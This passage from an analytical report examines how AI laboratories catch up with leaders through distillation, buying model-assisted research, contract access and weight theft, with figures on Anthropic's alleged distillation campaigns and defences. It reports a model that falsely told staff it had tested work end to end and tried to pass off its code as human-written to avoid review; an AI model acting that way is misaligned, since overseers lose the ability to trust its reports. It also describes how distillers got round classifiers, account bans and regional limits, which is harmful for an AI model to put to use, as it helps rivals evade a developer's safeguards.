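DeepSeek used a similar procedure on its own model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version of R1 wrote candidate answers, and DeepSeek mixed the best ones with other material to make about 800,000 examples.

### What an outsider cannot see

The original form of distillation requires more than the teacher's text. A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. The developer first softens them by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature, *T*:

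pₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sₖ is the score of token *k* and pₖ is its probability. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 5, 3 and 1.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The student can learn from these numbers that the second token was a reasonable alternative and the third was not. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that a teacher's probabilities contain much more information than the correct label alone. A higher temperature gives the less likely tokens more influence on training.

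The student's error, or loss, then has two parts:

loss = a × H(correct answer, student) + b × T² × H(teacher, student)

H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, which is lowest when the student's probabilities *q* match the target *p*. The developer chooses the weights *a* and *b*. Both models use the higher temperature in the second part, which shrinks that part's effect on the student in proportion to 1/T². Multiplying by T² corrects for this.

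Only someone with access to the teacher's probabilities can use this method. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't expose the necessary information. An outsider has only the text that the teacher happened to write, and trains the student to make each of its tokens more likely:

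loss = −Σₜ log q(token t, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

In the example, the outsider would usually see the first token and would not know how likely the second was. If it could ask the same question thousands of times, the second token would appear in about 12% of the replies. Averaged over many replies, the simpler loss equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full probabilities at a temperature of 1. The outsider therefore learns from a noisier version of the same target and needs more data to get equally close to it. Lambert prefers to call this training on synthetic data, and considers synthetic data arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

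The teacher's output is much more valuable if it includes the reasoning trace. A student that sees only a difficult question and the final answer has to learn in one jump what the teacher worked out in thousands of small steps. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that a trace shows how the teacher divided up the problem, used a tool or corrected an error. The student can learn from every token of it. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation. Some early research on reasoning relied on traces from Google's Gemini models, and Lambert thinks Google probably began to hide them because it feared distillation.

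A company can hide less of an agent's actions than of its reasoning, because customers need to see which commands the agent ran and which files it changed. A rival can train on that record even without the reasoning.

### How much a student learns

As part of its R1 release, DeepSeek tested distillation directly by fine-tuning several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares the fine-tuned models' scores on three tests: AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

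| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME, 97% on MATH and 87% on GPQA. The smallest still did well on MATH but scored only nine points above chance on GPQA. How much a small student seems to have learned therefore depends heavily on the test.

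Epoch AI says in a note that these students learned from R1's full probabilities, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) attributes the transfer to the fine-tuning dataset, which is text. If that is right, an outsider could have got the same results, because R1 shows its reasoning to anyone who runs it. An outsider who queries Claude or GPT-6 Astra doesn't get the same access to the model's reasoning.

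The same analysis reports that the students did better than small models DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. Yet reinforcement learning alone had raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's large model from 15.6% to 71.0%. One likely reason is that a small model finds too few good solutions by itself to learn much from them. A follower with a weak model therefore has more to gain from copying than one whose model can already solve some of the problems.

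The amount of text required is small by the standards of AI training:

800,000 examples × 5,000 tokens = 4 billion tokens

At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, that much text would cost $200,000. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained far more from Claude:

10 million exchanges × 10,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens

The first factor comes from an allegation by Anthropic, and the second is an assumption that Epoch AI took from Lambert. Lambert allows for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Including another company's alleged use of Claude, that comes to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks is enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks using ten times as many would have been very reasonable.

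It is harder to say how much compute distillation saves. On MATH, the R1 students matched models that had used orders of magnitude more compute in their initial training, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI therefore looked at broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller, distilled GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. However, GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some tests.

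These comparisons measure different things, since one counts training data and the other counts weights. Epoch AI concludes that they weakly suggest a several-fold saving in compute, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. If distillation made a follower's compute go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to 2.5-fold. That would help a follower more than anything else Epoch AI considered, including copying published methods and hiring researchers.

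### What the follower still has to do itself

Copying answers does not replace large-scale reinforcement learning, which Lambert considers necessary for training the best models. The model being trained has to generate its own attempts, because the training depends on which of its own tendencies work and which fail, and another model's attempts don't show that. Generating these attempts also uses most of the compute, and a company that is short of compute cannot avoid this by copying.

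A rival's model can still help with the other parts of this training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria to produce scores for training its own model. It adds that distillers may use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for a student model to practise on. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades during a live training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts. But once the tasks are written, a follower can use them at any time.

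Lambert also describes distillation as a research problem. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse. Epoch AI says that a distilled model may do well on the tests its developer cared about and less well elsewhere, especially when it has to recall facts. A follower can therefore appear closer to the leader than it is.

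A student model may still be able to overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes this largely to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. But Anthropic had access to the probabilities, the traces and the unfinished models, all of which a competitor lacks.

### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

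AI companies usually forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing one, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made larger allegations and named more companies.

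| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
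| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The September figures total about 190 million. They do not show how fast distillation grew, because the two reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

They also don't show how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but it first used them to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba used some of its access for research and engineering. If Moonshot did substitute Claude for its own Kimi model, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's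 service at the time may have measured Claude instead and so underestimated how far behind Moonshot was.

A detail from February shows how quickly a follower can respond to a release. When Anthropic launched a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It did not have to understand what had changed or design experiments first.

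Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment methods and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic also uses the allegations to argue for restricting AI chip exports to China, which would hold back its competitors.

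Other American companies have made similar complaints. In a letter to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Toner's Senate testimony (2026) cites the letter and a Google threat report on distillation. Anthropic's October announcement on distillation named Zhipu as an example, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

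Even people who accept that the campaigns took place disagree about how much they mattered. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, but the report gives no results. Lambert, writing after the February allegations, did not consider distillation crucial to how well the Chinese companies train their models. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect and were probably the work of a small team. His objection about scale does not apply to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before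 they restrict AI models because of it.

The R1 students show that a gain is possible, and Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough size, but neither establishes how far behind any of these companies would be without Claude. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs and comparing the results, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

### Anthropic's defences

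Companies have relied mainly on hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says distillers have repeatedly defeated its protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods have cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%.

The Tribune describes three kinds of defence at Anthropic. The company restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts. It screens requests with a two-stage classifier, a program trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. The classifier blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Anthropic also bans or limits accounts that keep trying and charges for some blocked requests. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic sometimes bans the accounts in a campaign less than two hours after it begins.

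Anthropic says distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. It measured this on its own platform, and KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited the result. A company can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 100 tokens, of which Anthropic detected 90. If they now take 20, and Anthropic detects only five because their methods are harder to spot, the measured fall is 94% but the true fall is 80%. The figure also excludes anything distillers now take from other companies' models.

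Even if the reduction really is 90%, it might not end distillation. A follower that had been collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning would still get 10 billion, and DeepSeek's student models learned from about 4 billion. A 99% reduction would leave it only 1 billion. The remaining tokens may also be of lower quality, because Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds.

Some of the restrictions cover only some products. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that one applies to every developer account only on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. None of the restrictions prevents customers from saving final answers, finished code or records of what an agent did.

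Defences of this kind cost the leader money. According to The Tribune, Anthropic acknowledges that it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Lambert doesn't expect any leading company to stop selling developers access to its models, because that access is a basic part of the business. But he says companies would restrict models to their own products if the models became so valuable that distillation was an extreme risk.

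### What a follower copies when the best model stays inside

All the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted generally available models. It had seen no attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public could not use. According to the report, Alibaba was collecting reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 between May and July. Anthropic had been using the stronger Mythos Preview since about March, so even a perfect copy of Opus would have given Alibaba a weaker model than the one Anthropic's researchers already had.

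The same models show how a withholding delay adds to the lag. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview in April, but a distiller needs answers rather than test results. The first model of this class that the general public could use was Claude Fable 5, whose release in June Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes. Suppose that a follower started collecting immediately, needed a month to gather and filter the answers, and then trained for three months, as in Epoch AI's illustration:

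3 months of withholding + 1 month of collecting + 3 months of training = 7 months

The follower would reach the level of Mythos Preview in October at the earliest, and only if the copy were as good as the original. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 in March, the follower would have finished in July. By October, Anthropic had newer unreleased models, including those behind the acceleration METR measured.

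Distillation thus makes the withholding delay more important. A follower spends less time working out a method because it can copy the results instead, but it cannot start copying until the model is on sale. In the example, the three months of withholding make up almost half of the lag. They would make up less than a third if the follower needed another three months to work out the method.

The public version of a model may also be worse at what a follower most wants to copy. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it silently altered how the model handled questions about AI research, according to Interconnects. By 11 June it had replaced this with a classifier, the approach it already used for other sensitive subjects. A follower that trained on the altered answers would have copied a model weaker at AI research than the one Anthropic had.

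Another internal advantage, which Lambert mentions, is that leading laboratories keep some models only to produce training data for others. The model a laboratory sells may therefore be distilled from one it keeps internal. A follower can then distil only the student, while the leader can use the original teacher, with its full probabilities and reasoning, to train every new product.

These measures hold a follower back only if the leader is well ahead of everyone else who sells a model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. What a follower can copy therefore depends on the best model any company sells. If OpenAI released something close to Anthropic's internal model, Anthropic would gain little by withholding its own.

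Followers can also buy other people's conversations. Many users in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude reach it through resellers, and Anthropic reports that some resellers save the conversations without telling the users and sell them to AI companies. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly trained on conversations from such vendors. MiniMax is said to have set up its own reselling business through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Because the questions come from ordinary users doing real work, this kind of collection is hard to stop, and the logs may be better training data than conversations based on invented prompts.

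Anthropic has made the logs less useful by preventing one account from reading the encrypted reasoning created by another on its newest models. But the logs still contain the visible answers, and resellers still have the conversations they saved earlier. Resellers cannot log the work of a model that has no outside users. If a laboratory's agents spend months running experiments with such a model, the records of those experiments are probably the best material for teaching another model to do research.

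## Using the leader's model to do one's own AI research

If a leader's model is good at AI research, a follower can buy access and use the model for its own research, without training on anything the model writes. The better the leader's public model is at research, the more useful research the follower can buy. This is possible only because of automation, and it weakens the argument that automation cuts rivals off.

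### Buying research by the token

Instead of distilling a leader's model by training on its answers, a follower can pay for the model to do research and use the results directly. If Claude finds the fault that keeps crashing a training run, or rewrites the training code to run twice as fast, the follower's next model is cheaper to train even though it isn't trained on Claude's text. A single repair may take only thousands of tokens, while distillation takes billions, so the repair is harder to spot among ordinary customers' requests. A company can also do both, as Anthropic alleges Alibaba did.

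This kind of labour is cheap. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues' agents cost, including compute for small experiments, a follower could run 100 agents day and night for a year for about $19 million:

100 agents × 8,760 hours × $22 ≈ $19.3 million

That is about a tenth of the smallest pay package that Meta reportedly offered leading researchers in 2025. The same work is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model matched or beat Fable 5, which was then less than three months old, on tests of coding agents at roughly half the cost per task.

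A follower that pays to use the leader's model gets help of uneven quality. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models stated that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one case, the model falsely told staff that it had tested some work end to end. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. The follower still needs people who can choose the experiments and catch the model's mistakes.

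Even so, access to the model can stop a gap from growing. Suppose the leader and a follower each gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index until a new model doubles the leader's pace to 30. Three months later the leader starts selling the model, and the follower has enough compute and uses it equally well. In those three months the leader gains 7.5 points and the follower 3.75, so the gap widens by 3.75 points. After that both companies advance at the same pace. If the leader never sold the model and the follower had nothing comparable, the gap would widen by 15 points every year.

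The follower also takes risks. It has to send its code and experimental results to a competitor, and Fable 5 came with compulsory data retention, according to Interconnects. It also has to trust the model. According to Anthropic's June card, releasing Fable 5 to the public created a new risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other large AI developers.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

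Anthropic tried to restrict this use of its model when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post said that the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Users would see a notice whenever this happened. The 319-page system card described a fourth restriction, on page 13, that Anthropic had left out of the post.

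*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. It covered "requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The examples were building the software for a model's initial training, linking many machines for a training run, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. It named three possible methods:

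- changing the user's prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- training a small set of weights to alter the model's behaviour

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Very few organisations train frontier models, so the limits could still cover most of what a competitor wanted to ask.

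Anthropic said it was worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems that pose similar risks", possibly without comparable safeguards. It first raised this concern in a February risk report. It also said that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that technical limits would also stop the companies most willing to break those terms.

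Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic backed down the next day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes a spokesperson: "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8.

The revised card of 11 June lists "accelerating frontier AI development" among the topics that trigger Fable 5's classifiers. According to the card, the classifiers "narrowly target frontier LLM development" and "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". In Anthropic's own apps, the newest Opus model answers flagged requests, and the user sees which model answered. For developers who connect their software directly to Claude, Anthropic blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the developer has chosen to let another model answer.

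It is unclear whether later models kept the rule. The introduction to the Fable 5.1 card mentions safeguards in "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity", but has no section like the one that set out the limits on frontier development. Anthropic may have dropped the rule or just stopped describing it there.

### The dispute over Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave a practical reason for hiding the limits. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains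 that an attacker probes visible safeguards by repeatedly rewriting a prompt and keeping the changes that avoid a warning. Without warnings, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is slightly worse than it should be.

But the essay raises the question of why Anthropic did not use secrecy against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous, if it works so well. Its readers disagreed about whether secrecy would work. One expected Chinese companies to learn within hours to recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted that this would be easy for someone who had never seen the model's full-strength work.

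Many researchers were most troubled that they could no longer trust any answer. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". He accepted Anthropic's right to filter questions on cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it had not done the same for AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who were reluctant to use Fable 5 because they could not tell whether their work would trigger the limits. Users also could not report false positives, because they would not know about them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* mentions the worry that academics would be unable to measure the model's real capabilities.

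Making the limits visible answered these complaints, but not the ones about competition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

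Anthropic's motive matters to rivals because it might help a careful competitor if it were concerned only about safety, but not if it were protecting its lead. Some evidence suggests that its concern about safety was real. It had described the risk four months before it released Fable 5, and a company that wanted to sabotage its competitors in secret would be unlikely to have announced the policy in a public document.

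On the other hand, the rule applies even to developers whose safeguards match Anthropic's, although Anthropic said it was concerned about those whose safeguards do not. Anthropic does make exceptions in cybersecurity, where vetted partners can use Mythos 5, though judging a competitor's safeguards would be harder than vetting a partner. Goldman also reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release, so it had an obvious interest in protecting its lead.

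None of this shows which of the two motives is behind the rule, since the rule serves both. A large sacrifice would be better evidence of concern for safety, but Anthropic gives up almost nothing by refusing 0.03% of traffic. The clearest test would be whether Anthropic refused to help a rival at least as careful as itself.

### Contract terms and OpenAI's dispute over Cursor

AI companies restrict rivals' use of their models first by contract. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit customers from using Claude to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services", which includes training any AI model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls this clause absurdly broad, because Anthropic could use it against almost any AI research. In practice, such a clause mainly restrains companies that choose to obey it. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its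 acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), Elon Musk admitted under oath that his company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which resemble xAI's own.

A company can also refuse a whole region, as Anthropic does with China, but the resellers that supply distillers can supply researchers too.

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor shows what can happen when a company tries to cut off a particular customer. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models, and it had offered OpenAI's for nearly four years. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, so a competitor now owned an important OpenAI customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in July that Musk's AI business trained its model Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor.

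Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing xAI's violations and an earlier breach of contract by Twitter after Musk bought it. OpenAI did not accuse SpaceX of planning to use its models for AI research.

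OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*, 2026), and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then, SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had been particularly careful about in August.

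Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement includes stronger protections covering how SpaceX and its users may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies have given few details, so it is unclear whether SpaceX's AI researchers may use Astra to develop Grok.

OpenAI has not explained its change of mind beyond crediting technical progress by both teams. TechCrunch, cited by Clubic, speculates that OpenAI wants more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX may hope to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If this is right, commercial interests led OpenAI to keep supplying a competitor it had said it did not trust.

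### What a refused follower can still use

If one company refuses to help a follower, the follower loses only the difference between that company's model and the next best one it can use. Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other companies' frontier models. A follower whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses that advantage but still gets help from a very capable model.

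A rival that loses access to the leader's model can also use other models. If OpenAI had cut off Cursor, Cursor's users would still have had Grok and models from Anthropic and Google, according to tbreak. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that they could also have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a company that has already downloaded it.

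Frontier research is also hard to recognise from individual requests. A follower might ask Claude to speed up a program that reads files, then to write a function that saves its progress every hour, and later to find out why one machine in a cluster is slow. Any software company could ask for the same things, and the follower can assemble the pieces into a training system without mentioning it to Claude.

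A classifier meant to catch such requests will also flag many innocent ones. Suppose that 300 in every million requests concern frontier development, in line with Anthropic's 0.03% estimate. If a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it flags 270 requests correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Almost four in five flagged requests would then be innocent. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. If Anthropic made the classifier less sensitive to spare such users, more of its rivals' requests would get through.

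A company that wants to be sure competitors do not use its model for research therefore has to keep the model off the market, at least until others sell one as good. Anthropic had held back the models behind the speed-up that METR measured, though perhaps for other reasons.

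## Stealing weights and research secrets as a substitute

A follower that cannot buy access to the leader's best model, or train on its answers, can still try to steal the model. If theft worked well enough, the leader would gain little by keeping its automated researchers to itself.

### When a follower gains more from theft

According to the substitution claim, a follower gains more from theft when it can learn less by lawful means, so it will attempt more theft if the difficulty, expense and penalties stay the same. A company that expects to read about a competitor's method in a paper next month has little reason to steal it now, but much more if it would otherwise need a year to work the method out. Fist and colleagues warn that automation could create a growing gap between a company's internal models and those it sells, which would make the internal ones more tempting to steal.

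For a follower that considers only costs and benefits, theft pays if:

chance of success × months saved × value of a month > cost of the attempt + expected penalties

Suppose a month of progress is worth $50 million to the follower, and an attempt to steal a method succeeds one time in five and costs $40 million, including expected penalties. If the follower would learn the method lawfully in three months anyway, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 3 × $50 million = $30 million, less than it costs. If secrecy lengthens the wait to six months, the attempt is worth $60 million, more than it costs.

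The claim could be wrong for several reasons. An intelligence service that has been trying to get into AI companies for years may already steal everything it can reach, so a stronger motive would change little. Another lawful channel may also replace the one that closed, for example if a second company sells a model almost as good as the leader's.

Theft may work only alongside lawful channels such as hiring. A stolen training recipe is more useful to a company that has hired somebody who understands it, so if hiring from the leader stops, the recipe could become less valuable to the follower. Stealing may also become easier or harder, because automation affects how hard a laboratory is to break into.

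### What a thief gets

| Stolen material | What the thief can do with it | What the thief still needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, distil it, retrain it for other purposes | Compute to run it | Until the leader's newer models leave it behind |
| Code and training recipes | Skip much of the search for a method | Compute and data for a training run, engineers who can adapt the code | Often for several generations of models |
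| Records of experiments | Avoid approaches that failed, see what the leader plans to try | People or agents who can interpret the records, compute to act on them | Plans date quickly, lessons from failures more slowly |

Stealing weights gives the largest immediate saving, because the thief does not have to pay for training. Weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a cheap one-terabyte portable drive.

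A thief that runs the weights on its own machines can see the model's probabilities and its full reasoning, which companies hide from customers, so it could distil the model far better than an outsider who pays for answers. It would also escape many of the leader's restrictions. Anthropic's classifiers that block requests about frontier AI development, for example, are separate programs that a thief would not run. Stix and colleagues add that a company's internal systems may lack safeguards that the versions sold to customers have.

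A rival that steals code and training recipes still has to pay to train a model, but they stay useful for longer than stolen weights. If the leader has found a way to get the same result with half the compute, a follower that steals the method can use it in its next model and probably in the one after that. Methods are also easier to take than weights, because the main points of a recipe might fit in a few pages and an employee could memorise some of them.

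A rival that steals the leading laboratory's experiment records can learn much of what it would learn by hiring one of that laboratory's researchers, and agents' logs make those records more complete. No human team could read the logs of thousands of agents, but the rival could have its own agents search them for the few results that matter, and could train a model on the rest.

In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt argue that stolen algorithms are much easier to use than stolen designs for physical products. They point out that China has struggled to turn blueprints into a commercial jet, whereas a programmer can learn directly from an algorithm. Their argument is most convincing for weights, which work as soon as a thief has the right software and chips. But a large training run also depends on judgement that nobody has written down, so stolen training code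 may be more like a jet blueprint than they suggest.

### What changes when the stolen model does research

A thief that steals the weights of an automated researcher gets a copy of the workforce that develops the leader's products, not just a copy of one product. It can then use that workforce to develop products of its own.

How fast that workforce runs depends on the thief's compute. Even with a tenth of the leader's chips, the thief might run many more agents than it has human researchers. But the agents' experiments need the same chips, so each extra agent leaves less compute for testing ideas. And as long as agents need people to choose the problems and check the results, the thief's staff also limit how much it gains.

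A thief may also end up with a model that the leader withheld for good reason. If someone had stolen GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, they would have had a model that OpenAI did not trust to stay within its instructions, and would have had to find that out themselves.

The rates of progress in this example are made up. A follower is 10 points behind the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leader gains 15 points a year and the follower, which has less compute, gains 10. The follower then steals the weights of the leader's best model, which closes the gap. A year later, the leader is 5 points ahead.

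| What the follower steals | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points | 20 points |
| The weights, once | 5 points | 10 points |
| The weights, once, and methods that raise its pace to 13 points a year | 2 points | 4 points |

A single theft of weights leaves the follower 10 points better off at every later date, but the gap keeps growing by 5 points a year, so after two years it is as wide as before the theft. Stolen methods slow that growth because they speed up the follower's own progress. Repeated theft works even better, because if the follower could take the newest weights every six months, the gap would never exceed 2.5 points.

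Stealing an automated researcher's weights should also speed up the thief's progress, though by less than automation speeds up the leader's if the thief has fewer chips. Suppose automation raises the leader's pace from 15 to 30 points a year and the thief's from 10 to 15. The gap then reaches 15 points within a year of the theft. Automation therefore makes the weights more valuable to steal, but it also makes a thief with little compute fall behind again sooner.

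### What East Germany gained from stolen technology

Economists can rarely measure the gains from espionage, because spies keep their records secret. East Germany is an exception. Its secret police, the Stasi, logged the information that its agents in the West sent home, and most of the database happened to survive the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate how much the stolen information helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

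The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, according to a 2017 version of the study. Most informants were men in salaried jobs, often mid-ranking engineers, and half of them supplied four items or fewer. The Stasi's evaluators had tagged each item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors.

They then looked at productivity, meaning the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. For each sector, they estimated how the gap between West and East changed over the three years after the information arrived:

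change in gap = *a* × stolen information + *b* × difference in patenting + *c* × initial gap + sector effect + year effect

Here the gap is on a logarithmic scale, and stolen information is measured in items per million euros of East German output. Patents stand in for each country's own research. The last two terms control for lasting differences between sectors and for events that affected every sector in the same year. In the 2017 version, *a* is −0.049. In a sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros (one standard deviation), the gap therefore narrowed by about 7% over three years (−0.049 × 1.4 ≈ −0.069).

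The Stasi might have concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson also made estimates that relied only on informants already in place in 1970, and others that relied on active informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate, though not reliably so. The stolen information was also not clearly related to productivity in 18 other developed countries, which had not received it.

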